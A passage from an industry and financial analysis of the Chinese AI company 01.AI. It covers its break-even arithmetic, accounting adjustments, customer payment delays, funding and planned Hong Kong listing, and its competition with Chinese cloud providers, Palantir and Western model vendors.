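Even at the bottom of the estimate, though, a wage bill of 200 million yuan would not mean a profit of 50 million. 01.AI also has to pay for:

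- computing power to tune, test and run models
- servers that it resells to customers
- outside contractors
- offices, and flights to customers on several continents
- lawyers and auditors preparing the listing
- invoices that customers never pay

According to 贝隆, Lee says total spending has fallen sharply over the past year, though he has not given an amount. The drop is plausible because the company no longer trains large models.

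A simple formula shows how much revenue the company needs. Let F be its fixed costs, mainly wages and offices, and m the share of each yuan of revenue that remains after paying for servers, computing and contractors. It breaks even when revenue reaches

R = F / m.

With fixed costs of 300 million yuan, 01.AI would need revenue of 375 million yuan to break even if it kept 80% of its revenue before fixed costs, 500 million if it kept 60%, and 750 million if it kept 40%. Revenue of 750 million in 2026 would be enough in all three cases, but 250 million would not be enough in any. The share it keeps depends heavily on how much hardware it sells, so a few large server orders could raise revenue without bringing the company closer to a profit.

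Press accounts differ on when Lee expects 01.AI to break even. The Huxiu commentaries from June and July both give 2026. In the printed speech, however, Lee promised to break even in one quarter of "next year", meaning 2027, and 贝隆 reports that he pointed to 2027 again in July. 01.AI may once have had an earlier target, but the full speech is better evidence than a summary of it, and it suggests that the year in the commentaries is wrong.

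Chinese companies and public bodies often accept projects just before the end of the year, so a supplier's revenue can be concentrated in the last quarter. One profitable quarter would therefore be weak evidence that 01.AI makes a profit over the full year. For example, if it spent 90 million yuan every quarter and recorded revenue of 40, 50, 60 and 150 million, it would make a profit of 60 million in the fourth quarter but lose 60 million over the year.

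The result will also depend on which profit figure the company reports. Huxiu's June commentary predicts that it will use adjusted profit, which leaves out the cost of employees' share options. 01.AI is granting 20 million new options in 2026, and Lee has promised a much larger round before the listing. Accounting rules require a company to estimate its options' value on the day it grants them and spread that value as a cost over the years employees must stay to earn them. If each option were worth 5 yuan, the 20 million would cost 100 million yuan, or 25 million a year over four years. The company pays out no cash, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of it.

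Another common adjustment, which can be much larger, removes losses on preferred shares. Many Chinese start-ups have sold investors preferred shares that carry a right to demand the money back. International accounting rules usually treat these shares as a debt that grows as the company becomes more valuable, so a successful funding round can cause a big loss on paper. It is reasonable to leave that loss out when judging the business, but less reasonable to leave out the cost of employees' stock options, because without them 01.AI would presumably have to pay its engineers more in cash.

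Lee wants 01.AI to be the first Chinese "AI 2.0" company to break even. "AI 2.0" is his term for AI built on large general models. As the June commentary points out, the term has no agreed limits, so whether 01.AI is first will depend partly on which other companies count.

### SenseTime, CloudWalk and late payment

SenseTime and CloudWalk, two older Chinese AI companies, became known for face recognition in the 2010s and sold much of it as custom projects. Huxiu's July commentary compares their financial accounts with 01.AI's prospects.

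| | Revenue, 2024 | Net loss, 2024 | Loss per yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | 3.77 billion yuan | 4.31 billion yuan | 1.14 yuan |
| CloudWalk | 398 million yuan | 696 million yuan | 1.75 yuan |

CloudWalk is closer in size to 01.AI, with about 60% more revenue than 01.AI had a year later. But both companies also paid for their own research, so custom work may not have caused their losses.

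Late payment is a better reason for concern. In 2025 SenseTime was waiting for more than 3.3 billion yuan that customers had owed it for over three years, according to the same commentary. That equals nearly nine-tenths of its 2024 revenue. A supplier can record revenue when the customer accepts the work, but it has to pay its engineers every month even if the customer hasn't paid. If it later expects to collect only half of a 50-million-yuan invoice, it has to record a loss of 25 million yuan, perhaps years after it recorded the sale.

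Fast growth makes the problem worse. If customers take t months to pay on average, the amount they owe at any time is roughly

yearly revenue × t / 12.

If 01.AI's customers took nine months to pay, they would owe it about 190 million yuan at annual revenue of 250 million and about 560 million at 750 million. As revenue grew between those levels, the company would have to find around 375 million yuan in cash, even if every project made a profit. That is more than the highest estimate of its yearly wages. If customers paid in three months, it would need only 125 million.

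China has tried to speed up such payments. Since June 2025, public bodies have normally had to pay smaller suppliers within 30 days of delivery, and large companies have had to do so within 60. A software company with fewer than 300 employees usually counts as a smaller supplier, so 01.AI should qualify. It may still not enforce this right, because few suppliers want to take legal action against a city that may soon decide whether to renew their contract.

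Lee has repeatedly said that 01.AI must avoid becoming another project-based AI company. In the May speech he contrasted projects, in which a supplier does what a client orders, with "co-creation", in which the two are partners and the supplier earns a long-term subscription. Subscriptions could help with payment if customers pay for each year in advance, because they would then be financing 01.AI rather than the reverse. Late payment would cause the same trouble under either arrangement.

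His incentive scheme offers special bonuses for the largest contract, the highest gross margin, the best recurring revenue and what he calls "three-high" products, a term he does not explain in the speech. Rewarding margins should discourage staff from signing contracts that lose money, but none of the bonuses is for collecting payment from customers, unless the "three-high" category covers it.

### The Hangzhou investment and the planned listing

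Lee has not disclosed how much money 01.AI has left, but his May speech contains a clue. He said that during the worst period, about a year and a half earlier, friends advised him to cut the staff to ten and live on the money in the bank for more than ten years. He refused, saying that leaving would be like putting out the lamp just before dawn. At a million yuan per employee a year, the friends' plan would have cost over 100 million yuan, which would pay the present staff for only about five months.

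In July 2026 Lee told Bloomberg that the company was raising money before listing in Hong Kong. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that he expected to finish the round at about the time 01.AI published its first annual results. "We're aiming for 2027, after the fiscal year-end," he said of the listing. The company's financial year ends in December, so it could apply early in 2027 with its 2026 accounts. According to 贝隆, when Bloomberg pressed him on the date, Lee said he hoped for 2027 and the financial figures were ready, but the company still had a lot to do before it could apply.

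If 01.AI applied early, investors would see the application before the promised profitable quarter, or at best soon after it, and would have to judge the company mainly on a year in which it probably made a loss. That need not prevent a listing. In its June commentary, Huxiu expects the company to use Chapter 18C, the Hong Kong listing rules for specialist technology companies, which do not require a profit.

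When the exchange introduced Chapter 18C in 2023, it set a lower minimum valuation for companies with at least HK$250 million of revenue in their latest financial year. 01.AI's 2025 revenue was roughly HK$270 million, just above that threshold. Companies above the threshold also had to devote at least 15% of their operating spending to research and development. 01.AI would easily have met that requirement while it trained its own models. It now has to show how much of its engineers' time goes into products, since work on one customer's system is normally counted as a cost of that sale rather than as research and development.

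Before listing, 01.AI also has to dismantle its offshore holding structure. In such a structure, investors own shares in a company registered abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, which controls the business in China. Their ownership has to be moved to a Chinese company, which requires their agreement and can create tax bills. The move also makes it easier for Chinese state funds to invest.

Hangzhou and its Linping district are investing several hundred million yuan in 01.AI through two funds, under an agreement signed on 28 October and announced two days later. The timing suggests that the investment is part of the funding round Lee described in July, and 金融界 describes it as part of the company's preparations for the listing. If the amount is 300 million yuan, it would cover about a year of wages, or most of the cash that slow-paying customers would tie up if revenue tripled.

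The investment is less useful for estimating 01.AI's value, because neither side has published the size of the stake. If 300 million yuan bought 4%, the company would be worth 7.5 billion yuan, slightly more than its $1 billion valuation in 2023. If it bought 10%, the company would be worth 3 billion yuan, less than half as much. Hangzhou also gets the company's headquarters and a base for bringing AI to local businesses, so it may have accepted a higher price than an investor interested only in profit.

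Lee told staff in May that the new funding round would push up the company's share price and make their options more valuable. Stock-market investors may be harder to convince. The Standard reports that by July, Zhipu's shares had risen more than sixfold since the start of the year, while MiniMax's had fallen by over 40%. 01.AI plans to spend the proceeds of its listing on research and on the expensive infrastructure behind its AI services, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal. The infrastructure spending is surprising because 01.AI's customers usually run its software on their own machines. If 01.AI means to run more of it for them, its costs will rise again.

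## Competition from cloud providers and other Chinese suppliers

A company can rent a language model from a cloud provider instead of having 01.AI install one. The provider runs the model in its own data centres and charges by the token. The largest Chinese cloud providers also sell fine-tuning tools, software for building agents, and private versions of their platforms that run on customers' own machines. Several smaller companies listed in Hong Kong sell much the same mix of models, data software and engineering services as 01.AI.

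### What the cloud providers sell

Alibaba Cloud sells access to models through its Bailian platform, where customers can also fine-tune them and build agents. Alibaba separately offers an office assistant to individual users of its Qwen app.

| Alibaba product | Price in China, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a cheap and fast model | 0.8 yuan per million input tokens, 2.7 yuan per million output tokens |
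| Qwen3.8-Max, then the best Qwen model | 12 yuan per million input tokens, 36 yuan per million output tokens |
| Office assistant, top plan | 128 yuan a month or 1,499 yuan a year |

The Flash price comes from 每日经济新闻's *阿里云：对Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价进行下调* (2026), the Max price from Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026), and the assistant's price from TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Introduces Paid Office Assistant Plans* (2026).

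In November Alibaba replaced Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen4-Max. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that this cut the cost of an average task on Alibaba's own Work360 test from 26.58 yuan to 11.16 yuan. An employee who costs 150,000 yuan a year costs 11.16 yuan for about nine minutes of work. Part of the saving comes from lower prices and part from the model using fewer tokens. EconoTimes' *Qwen4-Max Pricing in Singapore Undercuts Qwen3.8-Max by 25%* (2026) reports a 25% price cut in Singapore. If prices in China fell by the same percentage, the new model must use about 44% fewer tokens per task.

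Huawei Cloud offers Huawei's Pangu models and open ones such as DeepSeek's. Huawei also makes Ascend AI chips, so it can supply the chips, servers, cloud software and models for a private installation. This package suits state-owned companies that want to avoid American chips. It is harder to sell abroad because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American export rules.

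Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, mainly sells the Doubao models, along with tools for fine-tuning them and building agents. It charges more for longer requests. When ByteDance launched Doubao 1.6 in June 2025, short requests cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens. 01.AI cannot install the main Doubao models for its customers because ByteDance has not released their weights.

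Private installations compete with 01.AI most directly. Providers usually negotiate contracts for these installations one by one, so there is no price list to compare with 01.AI's.

### Renting or owning

| | Renting by the token | Installing locally |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nothing to buy, but the price can change at any time | A large payment at the start, then low running costs |
| Data | Leaves the company under a contract | Stays on site |
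| Upkeep | The provider's job | The customer's job, or 01.AI's for a fee |
| Better models | Available on the day of release | Available once someone has installed and tested them |

Owning is cheaper only above a certain volume. Let S be the price of the server, T the number of months it lasts, R the monthly running cost and p the rental price per million tokens. The two options cost the same when the company uses

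V = (S/T + R) / p

million tokens a month.

Take Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with about 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. overfeed.news' *Qwen adjusts pricing for three models on OpenRouter* (2026) gives its late-November price on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for models, as $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.60 per million output tokens. If employees mostly ask questions about documents, the model might read ten tokens for every one it writes. The average price is then

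(10 × 0.50 + 3.60) / 11 = $0.78,

or about 5.3 yuan per million tokens.

Suppose a server with eight H20 chips, which has enough memory for this model, costs 3 million yuan and lasts 36 months. That is 83,000 yuan a month. Electricity, space and repairs might add 17,000 yuan, and part of an engineer's time another 25,000, for a total of 125,000. The company breaks even at

V = 125,000 / 5.3 ≈ 23,600,

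or about 24 billion tokens a month. A question with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer uses 11,000 tokens, so the company would need nearly 100,000 such questions every working day.

One server might not even handle that workload. If all the questions arrived in an eight-hour working day, it would have to process about 37,000 tokens a second. At two calculations per active parameter for each token, that is roughly 1,300 trillion calculations a second, which is more than half the theoretical maximum of eight H20s and a higher share than most systems sustain. The server could handle the volume if agents also worked through the night. A cloud provider can more easily keep its machines busy because its customers don't all need them at the same time.

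The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a B300 server at the November price of 20 million yuan, the company would need more than 110 billion tokens a month, although the server could also process far more. Discounts for repeated text also raise the threshold. Zhang reports that Alibaba charges overseas users of Qwen3.8-Max $0.25 instead of $2 per million input tokens when the model has recently processed the same text. Agents constantly reread the same instructions and documents.

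If rental prices rose, owning a server would become cheaper than renting at a lower monthly volume of tokens. DeepSeek raised the peak-hour price of its V4-Pro model by 350% in 2026, according to Huxiu. OpenRouter's price for the Qwen model in the example changed six times between 15 October and 27 November. If that price doubled, owning would be cheaper from 12 billion tokens a month. A company that has its own server does not face price changes until it needs a new one.

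The calculation excludes the cost of connecting and organising the company's data, which applies whether the model is rented or owned. For most companies, cheaper tokens are a poor reason to buy servers, so 01.AI depends on customers who value control of their data.

Renters also get better models sooner. Alibaba made Qwen4-Max generally available 15 weeks after it launched Qwen3.8-Max. A renter could switch by changing a setting and rerunning its tests, while a company with its own server had to wait for the weights. In November Alibaba had promised open releases only for the smaller Qwen4 models. An older model may be good enough for searching contracts, but a company that uses agents for difficult work would probably notice the difference.

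### Alibaba's four roles

Alibaba competes with 01.AI, but it is also an investor, a partner in a joint laboratory, and the supplier of one of 01.AI's main model families. Alibaba's cloud unit joined 01.AI's 2023 funding round, but the size of its stake is not public. The two companies announced the laboratory in January 2025, when much of 01.AI's technical staff was moving to Alibaba, and have said little about its results since.

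Alibaba's investment gives it only a weak reason to want 01.AI to succeed. For example, if Alibaba owned 5% of 01.AI, and 01.AI won a contract that earned a profit of 1 million yuan, Alibaba's share would be 50,000 yuan. If Alibaba won the contract itself and made the same profit, it would keep the full 1 million yuan.

Alibaba has let customers run most of its open models in their own data centres for free, but has charged those who used them through Alibaba Cloud, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). The August article relays a report that Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open model.

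Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max with conditions, a more open policy than it had followed with Qwen3-Max. Huxiu reports that companies selling model access or AI work assistants need a separate agreement once that business reaches a certain size. Companies that use the model internally are exempt. Similarly, a company that provides inference or fine-tuning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to others must sign an agreement if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million of revenue in any 12 months.

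01.AI's 2025 revenue of 250 million yuan, about $37 million, is already above Moonshot's limit, but it is less clear whether the rule covers its business. The company fine-tunes models for other organisations, which is one of the services the licence names, but its customers then run the models internally. Boss AI might also count as a work assistant under Alibaba's terms.

01.AI can avoid the question by using models with simpler licences. Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, and it runs on consumer graphics cards once compressed, according to 钛媒体's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash have MIT licences. But Lee's description of open models as "basically free" no longer applies to all the best ones.

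Alibaba competes with 01.AI through its office software and its cloud platform, which includes a tool for building ontologies. 钛媒体's *Qwen3.8，是千问办公的“塞尔达”吗？*, a review of the office assistant's public test in August, argues that Alibaba wants to sell more than tokens. The reviewer found the assistant pleasant to use but thought such products still looked much alike. For now, the assistant helps individual employees, whereas Boss AI is meant to combine records from the whole company. Alibaba could narrow that difference by connecting the assistant to more of a company's systems.

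### Listed companies that do similar work

Wenge AI is probably the closest match to 01.AI. Scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it, and it sells software that helps organisations make decisions. Wenge AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes a data layer, an ontology, models and agents, a structure nearly the same as Wance's. One project, similar to Investment Officer AI, helps a state-owned energy company's investment arm analyse industries and risks. Wenge AI also plans to expand in the Middle East and South-East Asia, where Lee has been looking for customers.

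KrASIA reports that Wenge AI ranks eighth in China's market for enterprise language models, with a share of 2.2%. Many companies can survive in a market where the eighth-largest supplier has so small a share, but few can set prices. Such rankings are hard to compare. TMTPost's *China's Deepexi Files for Hong Kong IPO Amid Enterprise AI Pivot* gives Deepexi, a rival, 4.2% of a similar market in 2024, although its total revenue that year was lower than Wenge AI's, at 243 million yuan against 318 million. The two rankings must use different market definitions or count different parts of each company's sales.

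Deepexi, run by a former Huawei and Alibaba Cloud executive, sells ontology-based software mainly to manufacturers, according to its *2026 Interim Report* (2026). Fourth Paradigm, an older and much larger company, changed its name to Phancy in 2026. It sells platforms for running models and managing chips, as well as an ontology product, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.AI supplies 01.AI with GLM models but also installs them for its own customers, according to Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

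| First half of 2026 | Revenue | Gross margin | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phancy | 3,765 million yuan | 33% | Profit of 128 million |
| Z.AI, whole company | 954 million yuan | 26% | Loss of 2,072 million |
| Z.AI, local installations only | 129 million yuan | 38% | Not published |
| Deepexi | 284 million yuan | 56% | Loss of 32 million |
| Wenge AI | 173 million yuan | 55% | Loss of 88 million |

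Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of a sale, such as delivery engineers, servers and computing. 01.AI has not published its gross margin. Two other listed data-software companies, Xunce and Haizhi, had gross margins of 60% and 45%, based on Xunce's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) and Haizhi's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Xunce made a profit of 67 million yuan.

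These margins are higher than critics of custom work usually suggest. Wenge AI still loses money because it spent 119 million yuan on research and development in six months, more than its gross profit of 95 million. Some of this spending went on its own language model. If 01.AI's margin is similar, it could break even at a size where Wenge AI cannot, because it no longer has to train large models.

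Z.AI's gross margin on local installations fell from 66.0% in 2024 to 48.8% in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). It fell again, to 37.9%, in the first half of 2026. Z.AI says this was because it sold fewer plain models and more agents for companies, which were expensive to develop and deliver. The margin on those agents fell from 64.6% to 35.6% in a year, while revenue from them quadrupled. The agents are the part of Z.AI's business most like 01.AI's, and growth had not yet made them cheaper to deliver.

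Deepexi's results also show that a company can break even in one quarter, as Lee plans to do in 2027, and still lose money over a longer period. Deepexi made a profit of 30 million yuan in the second quarter of 2026, but it had lost 62 million in the first. Revenue more than quadrupled between the two quarters, and the growth rate implies that it rose from about 54 million yuan to 230 million. Deepexi also set aside nearly 18 million yuan for bills that customers might not pay.

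### What kind of customers they have

Most of Wenge AI's customers are small. Its most important clients, just over 30 of them, brought in about 101 million yuan in the first half of 2026. The other 260 or so brought in 72 million yuan, an average of less than 300,000 yuan each. Lee avoids contracts of that size.

KrASIA's figures support his choice. Wenge AI kept only 55.4% of its customers in 2025, but revenue from existing customers grew 39.5% because the large ones bought more. However, small contracts may help Wenge AI find large customers, and 01.AI has to find its large customers in other ways.

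Relying on large customers is risky too. Wenge AI's largest customer accounted for 19.1% of its revenue in 2025, and its top five for 37.6%. Z.AI's top five accounted for 40% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. A few large customers account for most of 01.AI's orders, so its revenue is probably at least as concentrated.

On-premises work made up 72.7% of Wenge AI's revenue in 2025, and subscriptions made up 14.2%. Huxiu reported a far higher subscription share for 01.AI, nearly half of its orders, though the two companies may classify multi-year contracts differently.

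Wenge AI also publishes its average delivery time, which was 72 days in the first half of 2026. That makes Lee's claim of one or two months believable, but delivering that quickly would not put 01.AI far ahead. Wenge AI's average includes many small projects, which presumably take less time than connecting a large company's accounts, sales records and meetings.

### Are customers leaving local installations?

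Local installations, which are also 01.AI's kind of business, made up 73.7% of Z.AI's revenue in 2025 but only 13.5% in the first half of 2026. The share fell mainly because cloud revenue grew to 28 times its level a year earlier, led by software developers who used Z.AI's models to write code. Revenue from local installations fell by only 20%, partly because Z.AI chose to sell fewer of them. Some customers also moved from local models to Z.AI's cloud service.

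Phancy expects companies to use both private installations and rented models. Its platform business, which includes private installations, grew by 30%, while its revenue from selling tokens grew almost tenfold to 464 million yuan. A company could sensibly keep its board minutes on its own machines and rent a stronger model to write code or marketing copy.

Phancy also sells agents for a share of the results, the arrangement Lee described to the Financial Times. This business earned 214 million yuan in the half-year but grew by 4.9%, far more slowly than the rest of the company. The slow growth suggests that payment by results is hard to expand quickly, even for a company with more than ten years of experience. It does not prove that demand is weak, because Phancy has deliberately limited the business to a few industries.

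### Where 01.AI is stronger and weaker

Z.AI wants customers to use GLM, Volcano Engine wants them to use Doubao, and Alibaba has good reason to promote Qwen. 01.AI can recommend whichever model works best and replace it without admitting that its own product has fallen behind.

01.AI's freedom to choose among models is useful but not unique. Phancy says it has adapted more than 200,000 combinations of models and chips, and cloud providers offer other developers' open models alongside their own. 01.AI's independence may matter more than its choice of models. For example, a retailer that competes with Alibaba's shops may not want Alibaba's engineers handling its sales records, even if the contract protects those records.

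Lee's access to chief executives is harder to copy, although this advantage depends heavily on him. Large technology companies can also arrange meetings with chief executives, but few have a founder who personally handles the first conversation.

01.AI is much weaker in computing. Z.AI runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and says this helped cut its cost per token by 80% in 2026. 01.AI doesn't need such a cluster to serve customers who buy their own servers, but it would need one to compete for those who prefer to rent.

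01.AI also has far fewer people and much less money for sales than its rivals. Wenge AI employs 237 people in research and development, about as many as 01.AI's whole staff. Z.AI spent 178 million yuan on selling and marketing in six months, about 70% of 01.AI's revenue for all of 2025. Phancy's platform business had 7 billion yuan in unfilled orders. Such rivals can keep specialists for banking, energy and manufacturing at the same time, while 01.AI has to move the same engineers between industries.

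### The cloud providers' best case

The cloud providers' biggest advantage is that they already have much of the data that 01.AI spends months connecting. Many Chinese companies hold meetings, send messages and approve expenses in Alibaba's DingTalk or ByteDance's Feishu. An assistant built into that software could use the records under the permissions the company has already set. 01.AI would first have to get access to the records, copy or query them, and reproduce the permissions. A company whose databases also run on Alibaba Cloud could add an ontology under its existing contract.

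A cloud provider can also afford to send a team of engineers at cost, or even free, if the customer then rents computing for five years. 01.AI has to earn its money from the software and the team. If Alibaba also offered forward-deployed engineers to its hundred largest customers, 01.AI would struggle to match the price.

Better models strengthen this case, because a customer who rents a strong model needs fewer of 01.AI's engineers. If the project goes wrong, a chief executive may also find it easier to defend choosing Alibaba or Huawei than choosing a company with about 240 employees that has yet to break even.

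In an October Caijing article favourable to the company, 01.AI replies that plain access to a model provides only basic intelligence, that standard agents handle small, separate tasks, and that traditional IT contractors don't understand the latest AI well enough. The first two points are fair criticisms of the cheapest cloud products but much weaker criticisms of a private installation with an ontology and a team of engineers.

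The advantage of already holding a customer's data is also limited. DingTalk may have the messages about a late delivery, but the invoices may be in software from Yonyou and the production records in a system that the factory bought fifteen years ago. A cloud provider has no great advantage in connecting them. It also earns more when the customer uses more tokens, whether or not the customer's profits improve.

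Cloud providers are therefore likely to win most ordinary projects, such as customer-service agents and writing assistants, which Lee says he does not want. 01.AI has a better chance with companies whose messy data is spread across many suppliers' systems, and with those that distrust the large technology groups. Foreign governments that want local control are another possible market, though Huawei and Alibaba also sell abroad. In China, the large cloud providers have not needed to compete hard for contracts worth 20 million yuan, because a single big computing customer can be worth far more. They could start competing harder if 01.AI shows that such contracts are profitable.

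## Competition from Palantir and other Western vendors

01.AI and Palantir rarely compete for the same customer, although Kai-Fu Lee calls his company "the Palantir of China", according to The Next Web. When Palantir listed in 2020, it said it would not host its software in China. Lee has ruled out the United States, where Palantir earned 84% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The two can therefore compete only in other countries, where 01.AI does about half its business by Lee's account. In those countries, 01.AI also competes with American, French and Canadian companies that sell language models, including some that customers can run on their own machines.

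### Palantir's results, and how long they took

Palantir's revenue was $2.31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 96% more than a year earlier, according to the results and investor call transcript in 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Operating profit was 47% of revenue, or 62% excluding employee share awards and the taxes on them. Just over half of the revenue came from companies and the rest from governments. Stock Analysis' *Palantir Technologies Inc. (LON:0A7R)* (2026) lists 2025 revenue of $4.48 billion, about 120 times 01.AI's.

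Peter Thiel and others founded Palantir in 2003, and its first profitable full year was 2023. It began with counterintelligence work for the American government, using seed money from the CIA's investment arm, SecurityWeek reports. Before its listing in 2020, the company disclosed that it had never made a profit. Tech Monitor reports losses of about $580 million in both 2018 and 2019, and revenue of $743 million in 2019.

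Palantir made those losses despite high gross margins. Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) calculates that Palantir kept 72% of its revenue after direct costs in 2018 and 67% in 2019, as much as many ordinary software companies. But Palantir spent almost all of that on sales and marketing, which includes part of the cost of its pilot projects. A supplier can therefore report a high gross margin while its engineers do a lot of custom work that customers barely pay for. Investors who read 01.AI's prospectus will need to check where it records the time its engineers spend on pilots.

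Lee told Huxiu that Palantir was too early rather than struggling, and that people took it for a systems integrator until AI caught up with its approach. Palantir's growth rates support him, since revenue grew by 25% in 2019 and almost doubled in the year to September 2026. But Palantir needed investors to cover its losses in the meantime. In 2019 it lost 78 cents for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, 01.AI would have lost 195 million yuan in 2025, and the several hundred million yuan from Hangzhou might last only a year or two.

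Palantir also depended heavily on a few customers. Government Technology's *Palantir Reveals Business Details Before Going Public* reports that its 20 largest customers supplied 62% of its revenue in the first half of 2020. In the year to September 2026, the top 20 paid an average of $146 million each, or about 40% of its revenue. A company can evidently outgrow this kind of dependence, but Palantir still had it in 2020, when it was 17 years old, and 01.AI is three.

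Palantir's figures are also a reason for some caution about 01.AI's order total. In September 2026 Palantir had $13.4 billion of contracted work remaining. A stricter accounting measure, which excludes work that customers can cancel at will, among other things, put it at $4.9 billion, or 37% as much. If the same share applied to 01.AI's 1.5 billion yuan of orders, about 550 million yuan would be firm. 01.AI's contracts may be harder to cancel, but it has not published their terms.

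The value of Palantir's new contracts grew by only 6%, to $2.9 billion (Gerut 2026, *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). Large deals make this figure jump from quarter to quarter, but several quarters this weak would eventually slow revenue growth.

### Where the comparison holds

| | Palantir | 01.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data integration | Customers have used it for years | Part of Wance, announced in July 2026 |
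| Ontology | Central to the product | Central to Wance |
| Engineers on site | Yes | Yes |
| Government customers | Half of revenue, much of it military | Chinese cities and Kazakhstan, civilian projects |
| Local installation | Yes, even without a network connection | Yes, the usual arrangement |
| Pricing | Paid pilot, then a yearly contract | Consulting fee that only covers costs; the rest depends on the customer's business results, Lee says |
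| Revenue, 2025 | $4.48 billion | 250 million yuan, about $37 million |
| Customers | 954 at the end of 2025 | Total not published |

Lee told the Financial Times that 01.AI's business model resembles Palantir's because advisers first help set the strategy and other staff then carry it out. Both companies also connect a customer's systems through an ontology and send engineers to work out what the software should do. Palantir's version has been used much more. On the November call, Ryan Taylor, its chief revenue officer, said the American aviation regulator considered moving from scattered data to an ontology the decisive change. The regulator estimated that it would otherwise need hundreds of analysts to do the same work.

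Prices differ more. 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) has Taylor's examples of pilots that became larger contracts:

| Customer | Pilot | Yearly value of the later contract |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial materials company | Nearly $3 million | $29 million |
| Sports company | $1.6 million | About $21 million |
| Home appliance company | $1 million | $15 million |
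| Clothing company | $2.5 million | $11.5 million |

Palantir's pilot for the materials company cost $3 million (about 20 million yuan), probably as much as an entire contract with 01.AI. A manufacturer in Vietnam or Serbia that can't afford Palantir might be able to afford 01.AI.

Taylor chose four successes and did not mention any pilots that failed. A better measure is net dollar retention, which compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then, counting those who left as zero. Palantir's was 165%, so those customers as a group were spending 65% more. 01.AI has not published its net dollar retention.

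Palantir and 01.AI differ most in government work. Palantir's Maven system, which the American military uses, has more than 100,000 users. Palantir's close ties to the Pentagon and the CIA put off some foreign buyers. In 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik published an internal army report that advised against using Palantir because the army could not rule out American access to its data. 01.AI has no published military work, which may help it with civilian ministries, although buyers who worry about American access to their data may also worry about Chinese access.

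"The Palantir of China" is therefore a fair description of how 01.AI works, but it is at least ten years premature as a description of the company's size or record.

### The Airbus A350

In 2015 Airbus wanted to build its new long-haul airliner, the A350, much faster. According to Huxiu, production involved four countries, several factories, hundreds of teams and five million parts. Palantir put the production schedules, team rosters, parts deliveries and quality defects on one platform, and A350 deliveries sped up by 33%. Huxiu gives no source for these figures, but they match Palantir's account, so they probably came from Palantir.

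Shared data could save time. Suppose a wing arrives with a faulty bracket. The quality system records the defect, the parts system has the replacement's delivery date, and the roster shows which team is free. A planner who can see all three can move the team to another aircraft that afternoon, instead of finding out days later that it has been waiting.

The 33% is harder to interpret because it could refer to speed or time. If an aircraft used to take 12 months to build, a 33% higher speed would reduce that to nine months, while a 33% shorter time would reduce it to eight. Production of a new aircraft also speeds up without new software, as workers learn the job and suppliers solve their early problems. Airbus delivered 14 A350s in 2015 and 49 in 2016, and software could not account for all of that increase. To isolate Palantir's contribution, one would need to know how fast Airbus expected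 to improve without it.

Even so, the Airbus case study has a named customer, a start date, a specific production line and a result that Airbus could dispute if it were wrong. 01.AI has not published a case study with all of these. Its poultry venture with CP Group could probably produce one first.

Palantir's work for Airbus began on one production line and later contributed to Skywise, a data platform that Airbus launched in 2017 to help airlines plan maintenance. More than a hundred airlines eventually joined. 01.AI hopes its applications for executives will likewise lead to a product with many users.

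### OpenAI and Anthropic send engineers

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and ready-made tools, especially for writing code. Caijing reports that more than 70% of Anthropic's core revenue comes from business customers paying at least $100,000 a year. Until recently, customers or consultants did most of the work of fitting the two companies' models to the customers' systems.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both set up businesses that send engineers to customers. Anthropic founded its services company with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and other investment firms, mainly to serve mid-sized businesses. Investment firms also back OpenAI's deployment company. Such firms own stakes in hundreds of businesses and can introduce an AI supplier to many chief executives at once. 01.AI relies mostly on Lee for introductions.

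These suppliers also work with Palantir. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on the November call that Anthropic's listing prospectus describes how AIG, an American insurer, automated the underwriting of complicated commercial policies. He said the whole process runs on Palantir's software and that Palantir and AIG implemented it. An insurer that can afford it can therefore already get a leading closed model, an ontology and experienced engineers for the same project.

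01.AI would find it hard to offer the same combination. 贝隆 reports that Lee is willing to support models from any country as long as they comply with the law where he sells them. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. 01.AI can use open-weight models from the West, but probably not the best closed ones.

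### Which Western models a customer can install

| Supplier | What it sells | Where | Local installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models, agents, engineers | Most countries, not China | Only its open-weight models, such as gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Claude models, coding tools, engineers | Most countries, not China | No |
| Mistral | Open and commercial models, engineers | Mainly Europe, some work in Asia and Africa | Yes |
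| Cohere | Models and an agent platform | North America, Europe, Japan, South Korea | Yes, with a commercial licence |
| Google | Gemini models and data tools | Most countries, not China | Yes, on approved hardware |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's and other models, data platform | Worldwide | Open models, but not OpenAI's best |
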